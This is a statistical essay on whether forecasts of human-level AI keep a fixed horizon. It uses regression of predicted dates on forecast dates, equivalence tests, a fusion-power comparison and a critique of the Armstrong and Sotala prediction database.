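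Real forecasts can imply a constant horizon too. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) describes the probabilities that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gives for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is 2030, four years away when Ord wrote. He puts 28% on the US presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. If such AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, 72% remains, and his new median is the point where half of that, 36%, has been covered. The next term covers 35%, so the new median falls in early 2033, again about four years away.

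Kokotajlo could therefore say "about four years" in both 2026 and 2029 without bias or bad news. His probabilities have a high peak in the next few years followed by a long tail, so once the peak has passed, most of the remaining probability is spread over later dates. Someone who heard only his two medians would see the same pattern as in the joke.

Ord also warns that the public tends to treat a named year as a deadline. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year for such AI to arrive, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then, so he thinks it more likely than not that 2028 will pass without it.

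### Why revisions should be hard to predict

The 2.5-year delay in the worked example is predictable, which looks odd if forecasters are supposed to have already accounted for everything they know. It is predictable because we ask forecasters about the arrival date only if AI has not yet arrived.

In 2020 the forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, including a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2030. The 2040 probability would rise to 100% if it arrived by 2030, and otherwise fall to 40/90, or about 44%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% = 50%, the same as the original forecast.

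The same holds for any other information. A forecaster who expects next year's news to lower the probability should lower it today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. People's political beliefs often shift in predictable directions as they sort into ideological groups. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that standard models of rational updating cannot explain these predictable shifts, though he doesn't think polarization is mostly irrational.

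The forecaster with a fixed horizon breaks this rule. The 2020 forecast implies a 10% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2050. If nothing has happened by 2030, the chance of arrival by 2050 should fall only to 67%, but naming 2050 as the new median lowers it to 50%. If the forecaster had known in 2020 that they would say "twenty years" again in 2030 regardless of the news, they should have given arrival by 2050 a probability of 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55% in the original forecast.

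A forecaster might reply that each delay had a good reason, because every problem researchers solved exposed another. That could justify a postponement or two. If it keeps happening, though, the forecaster should start to expect hidden problems and allow time for them. After that, some revisions should move the forecast date earlier, when fewer problems turn up than expected.

A single unexplained revision doesn't prove anchoring, because honest forecasters do get bad news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a way to test whether someone changes their mind too much. They add up the squared changes in a person's probability for an event until the outcome is known. If the person updates properly, this total should on average equal p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

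The drop from 67% to 50% adds 0.17², or about 0.03, to the forecaster's total movement. An unbiased forecaster who starts at 67% should average a total of 0.22, so the suspicious revision is only an eighth of the expected movement. For a belief that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin show that a total above 2.69 rejects proper updating with 95% confidence on one person's record alone. A forecaster would need almost a hundred revisions of this size to reach that total.

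Published dates are weaker evidence still. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a person reports only an expected value, such as an average arrival date, any sequence of reports could be rational, however erratic. A large jump may be reasonable for someone who thought that AI could take anywhere from five to five hundred years. Medians are also hard to interpret because good and bad news can move them by different amounts, even when the underlying probabilities balance. Surveyors who want to test for bias should ask the same people every year how likely AI is to arrive by a fixed date, such as 2050.

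A steady run of delays is stronger evidence of anchoring than one large delay, but it can also occur without anchoring. Unpredictable revisions must average zero, but they need not be equally common in both directions. Someone waiting for a breakthrough that could come in any year might lower their probability by one percentage point in nine years out of ten and raise it by nine points in the tenth, so several small delays in a row would be normal.

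Any bias in the forecasts may also come from something other than anchoring on a fixed horizon. When Augenblick and Rabin applied their measure to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than they would have with proper updating. An AI forecaster who pushes their predicted date back too far after a disappointing year may be overreacting to the news.

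Surveying more forecasters provides limited extra evidence of anchoring, because they all follow the same field. If a hundred experts each postpone their dates by 7.5 years after a bad decade for AI, they are all reacting to the same news, which may have justified the delay. The delay would be much harder to defend if they made it after good decades as well as bad ones.

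## Regressing the predicted date on the date of the forecast

To estimate the date slope, an analyst fits a straight line to a set of dated forecasts:

Y = a + bt + e

Y is the predicted date and t is the forecast date. The intercept, a, sets the height of the line, and the error, e, is the gap between a forecast and the line. Because the horizon is H = Y − t, subtracting t from both sides describes the same line in terms of horizons:

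H = a + (b − 1)t + e

The coefficient in the second equation is 0 for a fixed horizon (b = 1) and −1 for a fixed date (b = 0). Neither equation can show whether forecasters are biased, because a constant hazard also gives a slope of 1.

### A worked example

Suppose five people make the forecasts below. The average forecast date is 1983 and the average predicted date is 2004, so the average horizon is 21 years.

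| Forecast date (t) | Predicted date (Y) | Horizon (H) | t − 1983 | Y − 2004 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1980 | 20 | −23 | −24 | 552 |
| 1970 | 1992 | 22 | −13 | −12 | 156 |
| 1985 | 2003 | 18 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 1995 | 2020 | 25 | 12 | 16 | 192 |
| 2005 | 2025 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 462 |

The slope b is the sum of the last column divided by the sum of the squares of the fourth column, or 1,360 / 1,330 ≈ 1.02. The predicted date gets later by almost exactly one year for each year later the forecast is made, as it would if every forecaster answered "about twenty years".

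Five forecasts are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The squared errors around the line add up to 27.3. Dividing by 3 (five forecasts minus the two numbers estimated to fit the line, its slope and intercept) gives 9.1, so the standard error of the slope is √(9.1/1,330) ≈ 0.083. With so few forecasts, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.76 to 1.29. If someone repeated the exercise many times with new forecasts, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true slope.

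The two equations describe the same line, but it accounts for 98% of the variation in predicted dates and only 2% of the variation in horizons. Forecasts made 45 years apart will usually name very different dates, so the 98% is not evidence of a strong finding. The default significance tests also differ. Statistical software tests whether the slope is zero, which would mean a fixed date in the regression of dates and a fixed horizon in the regression of horizons. The test rejects a fixed date (p ≈ 0.001) but does not reject a fixed horizon (p ≈ 0.80).

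### Showing that a slope is close to 1

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few data, so the second result is not in itself support for a fixed horizon. The interval here includes both a horizon that shrinks by 2.4 years a decade and one that grows by 2.9. Over the 45 years of the example, the horizon could have shrunk by eleven years or grown by thirteen. Dropping the forecasts from 1970 and 1995 would widen the interval to between 0.35 and 1.65 and make b = 1 even harder to reject, so an analyst who treats failure to reject as support could strengthen the case for a fixed horizon by deleting data.

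In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is instead that the slope differs from 1 by enough to matter. The analyst chooses a band around 1 within which differences are too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out slopes outside it. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the band.

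*A statistical test to show negligible trend* (Dixon and Pechmann, 2005) proposed this test for ecologists who want to show that an animal population is stable. It counted a trend as negligible if the population would take more than twenty years to halve or double, or more than ten under a looser standard. Only one of the four amphibian populations tested gave significant evidence of no trend.

An analyst might call the forecast horizon fixed if it changes by less than two years a decade, which means a slope between 0.8 and 1.2. The 90% interval in the worked example runs from 0.83 to 1.22, so the data fail to show a fixed horizon. They would show one if the band were 0.75 to 1.25. Because the result depends on the band, the analyst must choose it before seeing the forecasts and justify the choice. Even the narrower band allows the horizon to change by up to nine years over the period of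 the example.

The date slope is easier to test for equivalence than many coefficients because its units, years per year, are easy to interpret. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) develops tests for standardised coefficients, which analysts use when the original units are hard to interpret. Standardising the date slope would make it harder to interpret, because the result would depend on how widely the forecast dates were spread.

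AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives a correlation of 0.13 between the forecast date and the horizon in an edited version of Armstrong and Sotala's database. A correlation this small can still go with a noticeable trend, because the change in horizon per year is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the horizons and divided by that of the forecast dates. If those were 60 and 15 years, the horizon would grow by about half a year per year, and b would be about 1.5. AI Impacts draws little from the figure, since most of the forecasts came from a period of only a decade or two.

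### Different people at different times

Even a precisely estimated slope may not describe any individual forecaster. Suppose one forecaster predicts 1990 in both 1960 and 1970, and another predicts 2030 in both 2000 and 2010. Each has a slope of 0, but a regression that pools the four forecasts gives a slope of 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.66. Because the interval excludes 0 and includes 1, an analyst would reject a fixed date and fail to reject a fixed horizon, even though both forecasters kept to a fixed date.

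This could easily happen with AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people are more likely to join the field if they expect progress soon. If each generation of researchers joins because it expects success within a working lifetime, each generation will start with a similar horizon. The pooled slope would then be near 1 even if individual researchers never changed their predicted date.

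The mix of specialists also affects the slope. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that, for statements since 2000 in the edited database, the median predicted date is 2033 among researchers working specifically on AGI and 2051 among other AI researchers. The database contains no AGI researchers from before 2000. Adding a group that predicts earlier dates only to the later years lowers the pooled slope, whether or not anyone has changed their mind.

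### Forecasts have to be about the future

By 1985, forecasters could no longer predict human-level AI for 1980. If the last three forecasters in the worked example had each said "next year", the most optimistic answer possible, their dates would be 1986, 1996 and 2006, and the slope would still be 0.47. The predicted date could not have stayed fixed over the whole period, so rejecting b = 0 on such data shows only that AI did not arrive when the early forecasters expected it.

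The constraint tightens as the record gets longer. For forecasts made at just two dates, the slope is

b = 1 + (change in horizon) / (years between the forecasts)

If people only give horizons between 5 and 50 years, the horizon can't change by more than 45 years in either direction. Over ten years of forecasts, b could then be anywhere from −3.5 to 5.5, but over ninety years it must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. A slope near 1 is therefore much less surprising in a record that goes back to Turing than in one that covers the last decade. An equivalence band that is reasonable for the short record may be far too wide for the long one.

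### Missing forecasts

People who answer "never", or name a date centuries away, are often missing from the data. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts collected in spring 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts put the median year at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065. Including the other 20% makes the median later. An overall chance of 50% is 62.5% of the 80%, and a straight line between the 50% and 75% points reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

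A cut-off at a fixed date pushes the slope b down, while a cut-off set in years from the forecast pushes b toward 1. If surveyors always ask about arrival before 2100, for example, the ceiling stays in place while the forecast date moves toward it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several "70-year" predictions in the original database from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction and ignored the other two answers. Repeating that question every decade and recording it the same way would produce a fixed horizon of exactly 70 years, almost regardless of what anyone believed.

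Negative predictions also go unrecorded in less obvious ways. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the database counted only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. Authors who write about life in 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may not if they expect it in 2080.

Striking predictions also get published more often. AI Impacts estimates very roughly that public statements give median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. A constant bias of this kind moves every forecast by the same amount, so it would change a but not b. It does affect b when the type of source changes over time. If the first three forecasts in the worked example were public statements, and the last two came from a survey that gave dates eight years later for the same views, the slope would rise from 1.02 to 1.23.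 Publication can also select for certain horizons. If editors in every decade prefer predictions ten to thirty years ahead, because nearer ones look reckless and later ones dull, published horizons will stay in that range even if opinion in the field changes a lot.

### Following the same people

The best remedy for changing samples is to ask the same people repeatedly and give each person their own intercept:

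Y = aᵢ + bt + e

The subscript i identifies the person. Optimists and pessimists can now have lines of different heights, and b measures only how each person's predictions change relative to their own average. In the four-forecast example, subtracting the first forecaster's averages turns the forecast dates of 1960 and 1970 into −5 and +5, and both predictions of 1990 into 0. The same happens with the second forecaster, so b is correctly 0.

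Testing whether individual forecasters change their predicted dates requires repeat predictions from the same person, which data collectors often discard. AI Impacts removed repeat predictions that the same person made within ten years, one of several edits that cut its database from 95 entries to 65. This stops a prolific forecaster from counting several times in a pooled regression.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI dates of two of the group's members, going back to 2018 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2021 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's first median, about 2070, is a guess that Lifland made later, based on a probability Kokotajlo gave for 2040.

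| Period | Kokotajlo's median | Approximate slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to December 2022 | 2070 to 2027 | −10 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 throughout | 0 |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 to the end of 2030 | 3.5 |

None of these slopes is near 1. But the forecasts from December 2022 and January 2026 alone would give a slope of about 1.1, because his horizon was between four and five years both times. Without the forecasts in between, a date that stays fixed for two years and is then quickly postponed looks like a fixed horizon. Lifland's median also fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by January 2026.

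A larger panel would be more informative than two colleagues. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may help separate real updating from noise because it surveys the same experts repeatedly. So far, 264 experts and superforecasters have answered both the first wave, in 2025, and the eighth, in 2026. Both times, they rated the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, so their answers can't be used to estimate a slope for predicted dates. The experts' mean rose by only 0.2 levels, but individual answers often changed more. Among all participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

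Even with separate intercepts, the common slope may average over forecasters who behave differently. If half the panel kept a fixed date and half kept a fixed horizon, the slope would be about 0.5. Panel members may also remember their last answer and repeat it to look consistent, which would make their dates seem more fixed than their beliefs are. A forecaster whose predicted date passes must still choose a later one.

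### Extreme horizons and shared news

Ordinary regression squares the errors, so one very late date can dominate the result. If the 2005 forecaster in the worked example had said 2105 instead of 2025, the slope would rise from 1.02 to 2.35. AI forecasts often contain such outliers. In the edited database, the dates by which people thought AI more likely than not have a mean of 2067 and a median of 2037.

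Median regression minimises the sum of the absolute errors instead, so a forecast 80 years off the line counts ten times as much as one 8 years off, rather than a hundred times. In the example, its slope is 1.00 with the original forecasts and 1.14 with the outlier. It can also be combined with an equivalence test, as *Estimating equivalence with quantile regression* (2011) does to test for negligible trends in amphibian numbers. A median can include people who say "never", as long as they are fewer than half, because it is the same however late their dates are.

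Another option is to regress the logarithm of the horizon on the forecast date. A change from 10 to 20 years then counts the same as a change from 50 to 100, and a coefficient of 0 still means a fixed horizon. But the coefficient measures a percentage change in the horizon, and a fixed predicted date no longer gives a straight line. Logarithms are therefore better for testing whether the horizon is fixed than for comparing a fixed horizon with a fixed date.

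Shared news is harder to deal with, because it makes forecasters' errors in any one year alike. If the errors of any two of 100 people surveyed in the same year have a correlation of 0.5, their average answer is about as precise as the average of two independent answers (100/(1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2). Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is only as precise as the average of about nine. Treating everyone as independent doesn't change the estimated slope, but it makes the confidence interval much too narrow.

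Analysts can correct for this with clustered standard errors, which allow errors to be related within a group (a cluster) but assume they are independent between groups. They can cluster by person to account for repeated forecasts and by year to account for shared news. The correction works poorly when there are few clusters. For example, three surveys in different years, each of a thousand researchers, provide only three points in time for measuring how opinion changes, however the standard errors are calculated.

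Forecasters sometimes influence each other through personal contact. Kokotajlo attributes moving his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument Lifland was developing with a colleague, and Lifland thinks his median fell in 2024 partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Their two records therefore provide less evidence than two independent ones would.

### Fusion power

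Fusion researchers have a similar joke, that fusion power is always thirty years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested it in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, using the horizon form of the regression. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and "always years", and added reports and editorials, for a total of 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. From each they took the predicted number of years until a demonstration plant would supply electricity to the grid, until the first commercial plant, or both. If a source gave a range, they used the midpoint.

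| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 23 | 26 |
| Change in horizon per year | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| Date slope (b) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 95% interval for b | 0.35 to 1.15 | −0.05 to 1.19 |
| Peak of the fitted curve | 29.2 years, in 2006 | 53.0 years, in 2001 |

The slopes and intervals for b are derived from the article's results table, which reports the two changes in horizon correctly, whereas the text swaps them. Takeda and colleagues take the falling straight lines as evidence against the joke, but neither line differs significantly from a constant horizon (p = 0.21 and p = 0.17). For commercial plants, the data can't distinguish a fixed horizon from a fixed date.

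Their stronger evidence comes from curves, which fit much better than the straight lines and do reject a constant horizon (p = 0.017 for demonstration plants and 0.004 for commercial ones). Horizons lengthened until the early 2000s and then shortened. Converting the curve for demonstration plants into predicted dates shows how much a single slope can conceal:

| Year | Horizon on the curve | Predicted date | Slope over the next decade |
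|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | 1.9 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 0.95 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | |

In the first decade, the predicted date moved later by almost two years for every year that passed. In the last decade it stayed at 2040, so the overall slope of 0.75 doesn't describe either period.

The early part of this curve is poorly supported, because only two of the forecasts for demonstration plants date from before 2004. One of them, a 1989 statement that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", may not have been its author's own forecast. The later part has more forecasts, but eleven of the 23 come from 2020 to 2022, when their authors were all responding to the same wave of private investment. The p-values are calculated as if the forecasts were independent, so they are probably too small.

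About eleven of the 26 commercial forecasts are quotations of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away, which is unsurprising because the search terms included "always years". Takeda and colleagues kept them on the assumption that authors quote the number that matches their own expectations. This may be partly right, because the number in the joke changed. It was 25 or 30 years in 1986, 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 to 2020. Without the jokes, only fifteen forecasts remain, but they show the same rise and fall, with average horizons of 36 years in 1989–1992, 54 in 1998–2012 and 22 in 2016–2022. Fusion researchers therefore don't seem to have kept to one conventional number, although the straight-line regression can't rule out that they did.

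Some fixed horizons in the data come from repeating an earlier forecast. Two of the entries for demonstration plants come from the 2005 and 2012 editions of a book by McCracken and Stott. Both editions give thirty years until a plant supplies the grid, in almost the same words, so the predicted date moved from 2035 to 2042. Takeda, a co-founder of a fusion company, similarly reused his own result. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, updated with his comments in May 2026, he says that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away. His curve gave that value for 2022, so repeating it in 2026 moved the predicted date from 2040 to 2044.

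## What the historical predictions show

The collection of dated predictions about AI is older and larger than the one about fusion. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and the familiar range of 15 to 25 years comes from them. The rest were other kinds of claim, for example that AI was impossible.

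### Turning sentences into dates

Most of the predictors didn't name a year and give it a 50% chance, so Armstrong went through the list and reduced each prediction to a single year:

| What the source gave | What Armstrong recorded |
|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50% chance | That year |
| The answers of several experts | The median expert's year |
| Only a date for AI somewhat below or above human level | That date, unadjusted |

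Armstrong published these rules with the data in *AI timeline prediction data*. He asked others to choose their own criteria in advance and work from a copy without his dates. He also noted that the list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

A second reading was useful because some phrases are ambiguous. Armstrong's examples are "within thirty years" and "during this century", which could each describe a range or an end date. I. J. Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century is ambiguous in the same way. Its horizon is seventeen years if it describes a range from 1965 to 2000, with a midpoint of 1982, and 35 years if it gives an end date. Under the midpoint rule, a prediction of "within forty years" that was meant as a range would have a horizon of exactly twenty years.

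AI Impacts later reread the predictions and recorded up to two dates for each: the latest year in which the statement implied that AI was less likely than not, and the earliest in which it implied that AI was more likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first. The medians were 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 for Armstrong's dates. A difference of three to seven years is large for a test of whether predictions fall inside a ten-year range.

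### A peak near twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala divided the predictions into expert and non-expert groups, then counted how many fell 16 to 25 years ahead. The two labels later proved wrong, but the total for both groups doesn't depend on them.

| Label in the 2012 study | Predictions | 16–25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-expert | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| All | 95 | 34 | 36% |

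Armstrong and Sotala called the first row "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range. They were more troubled by how closely the second row matched it, which suggested to them that experts and non-experts arrived at their dates by similar psychological procedures. In their conclusion, they described experts more firmly as "systematically preferring" the range. Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the same data to describe a "strong tendency" across all the predictions.

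"Weak" was the better word. Whether 34% is a lot depends on how many predictions would fall in the range if nothing were pulling them there, and the study has no such comparison. The answer varies a good deal with the assumed spread of horizons:

| Assumed spread of horizons | Expected share at 16–25 years |
|---|---|
| Even, from 1 to 50 years | 20% |
| Like waiting times under a constant hazard, with a median of 30 years | 15% |
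| Smooth around a median of 22 years, with about two-thirds between 12 and 40 (a lognormal curve) | 32% |

The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 62 predictions is about 23% to 46%. This excludes the shares implied by the first two spreads but includes the share implied by the third, in which opinions vary smoothly and nobody favours a round number. A histogram would look the same whether those opinions centred on 22 years because of the evidence or because of a convention.

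The collection also contains 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. Their horizons looked similar to those of the other predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala thought that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed predictions were bound to leave out most long horizons. For example, a prediction of "fifty years" made in 1970 could not have failed yet. The sample is also very small. If five of the 15 had been 16 to 25 years ahead, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 15% to 58%.

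The amount of disagreement limits how strong any shared anchor can be. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions commonly differed by fifty years. A shared anchor shrinks the differences between forecasters, so for two stated horizons to differ by fifty years, the estimates based on evidence alone would have to differ by 500 years if the anchor weight w were 0.9, or by 100 years if it were 0.5. It is therefore hard to believe that an anchor almost fully determines everyone's forecast, though a moderate effect is possible.

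### Six decades in one histogram

The histogram combines predictions from 1950 to 2012, so it can't show whether the horizon stayed the same. Much of the peak could have come from many forecasters naming similar dates. The median predicted date in the collection is 2030, and a prediction of 2030 made between 2005 and 2012 has a horizon of 18 to 25 years. In AI Impacts' edited version of the data, at least 41 of the 65 predictions were made in 2000 or later.

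The correlation of 0.13 between forecast date and horizon in that version is very imprecise. With about sixty predictions, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.37, which corresponds to a date slope between 0.5 and 2.5 under the standard deviations assumed earlier. The data are consistent with a fixed horizon, and also with one that shrinks or grows by several years a decade.

A single slope also conceals differences between groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates by which each group thought AI more likely than not:

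| Group | Made before 2000 | Made since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | No predictions | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2031 |
| Others | 2036 | 2101 |

The AI researchers' median shifted later by 63 years. The whole record covers little more than sixty years, so their slope can't be much below 1 and is probably higher. The futurists' median didn't move at all, as would happen if they were predicting a fixed date. Each median comes from three to sixteen predictions, mostly by different people in the two periods, so the medians can't establish either pattern.

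The earliest predictions don't fit a constant horizon well either. Six very early ones all had horizons below the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so one time in 64, or 1.6%. But most of these forecasters belonged to one small field and knew each other, so their predictions are not really independent.

Much of the rest of the collection also comes from a few circles. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, sorted the 65 predictions in the edited version:

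- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and talked to one another on mailing lists.
- 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

That leaves 19 others. (Muehlhauser gives 29, but that would bring the total to 75, and the three groups would then not make up about 70% of the collection, as he says they do.) More than a third of the predictions therefore date from a single two-year period and provide almost no evidence of how horizons changed.

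One participant in an online discussion of the 2012 study *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* saw little sign that predictors cited one another and thought many were making their own guesses. Another replied that people can absorb a colleague's view without citing it. The second view seems closer to the truth, given the mailing lists.

### The column that did not record expertise

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. One column recorded how the predictor had reached the date, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Sixty-two predictions had the "expert authority" label and 33 did not, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in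 the study. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

"Expert authority" seems to have included both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. AI researchers who supported a date with a model or an argument went into the other group. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber appear in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article contained the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert, but the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel did not.

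Grace thought only about ten of the 95 predictions were obviously in the wrong group, though about thirty were doubtful for other reasons. The label is therefore related to expertise, but too loosely to support a conclusion about experts. The study compared predictions that rested on unexplained expert opinion with all the others. It is not surprising that the two groups looked alike, since the same person seems to give reasons on some occasions and not on others. Kurzweil's date, for instance, hardly changes when he mentions trends in computer hardware.

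Even if the labels had been correct, the similarity between the two groups would not have been a strong finding, because there were so few predictions. The shares of 34% and 39% differ by about five percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 points lower among experts to 15 points higher.

The 2014 paper had meanwhile repeated the claim and added that the two groups' predictions had nearly the same standard deviation (26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, ignoring dates after 2100). It used the same data, so it isn't independent support. Anyone who cites either paper as evidence that AI experts' timelines are indistinguishable from other people's repeats the error.

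### Who says twenty years

Armstrong counted the predictions again by AI Impacts' four groups, and Grace published the result with her correction. The numbers in the last column are inferred. They are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce the percentages, and they add up to the totals.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Probable counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
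| AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

Armstrong concluded that, within the limits of very sparse data, every group except the last still had a clear tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead. This overstates the tendency among AI researchers, who were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away. A constant hazard with a median wait of thirty years would put 23% of horizons between 10 and 25 years, close to the 27% for AI researchers. The range is also wider than the 16 to 25 years used in the original count, so predictions are more likely to fall within it.

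AGI researchers and futurists fit the claim better. But if the probable counts are right, a gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers would arise by chance alone about one time in six.

Kruel's interviews allow a fairer comparison of AGI researchers with other AI researchers, because he asked everyone roughly the same questions at about the same time. AI Impacts gives median dates of 2031 for the AGI researchers and 2062 for the others, or about twenty and fifty years ahead. Only the AGI researchers' median matches the joke. The 2026 RAND review goes well beyond this result when it describes a horizon of 15 to 25 years as a bias of experts in general.

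The gap doesn't prove that AGI researchers were anchored. AI Impacts suggests that one group may have had more information, or that optimists may be more likely to join a field. It also cites a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in which computer scientists and other academics held similar views, so people who work on AI in some form don't always differ from outsiders.

### Predicting AI for the end of one's own life

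A rival claim is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared when people expected to be able to upload their minds into computers with when they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two dates matched for every person, but Maes kept no data.

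Kelly then collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would make the future impossible to imagine. About half of the predictions placed it within the predictor's own lifetime, assuming they lived to 100. This supports only a weak version of the law, in which people tend to expect the technology at some point before they die.

The 2012 study gave little support to the stronger version, in which the predicted date falls close to the predictor's death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 18% would have fallen that close.

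The law also implies that older people should give shorter horizons. If everyone predicted the year of their own eightieth birthday, a thirty-year-old would give a horizon of fifty years, a sixty-year-old would give twenty, and the correlation between age and horizon would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in the collection. The sample is large enough to exclude a strong effect but not a weak one. *The Maes-Garreau Law* also suggests that the law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI.

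We would expect a correlation near zero whether people of all ages were anchored on twenty years or were weighing the same evidence, so it doesn't favour anchoring over good judgement. It does count somewhat against the claim that forecasters choose dates just beyond their own retirement, because older researchers could then have chosen nearer dates than younger ones, and on average they didn't. Forecasters could still be choosing dates to avoid being checked if they all regarded about twenty years as safely distant.

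### How optimistic the early experts were

People often remember the first AI researchers as uniformly sure of quick success, and Muehlhauser did find real optimism between 1956 and 1973 when he read histories of the field and many of the original texts. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Moravec later said that McCarthy's Stanford project, founded in 1963, aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

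Others at the time were unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer could do if someone programmed it properly, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

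Pierce and Shannon gave no year in these remarks, so a collection of dated predictions would omit them. Most early publications on AI didn't discuss timing, and Muehlhauser thinks most early AI scientists may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. The short horizons at the start of the record may therefore reflect who chose to publish a date. If they do, typical horizons in the field grew less over the following decades than those in the collection.

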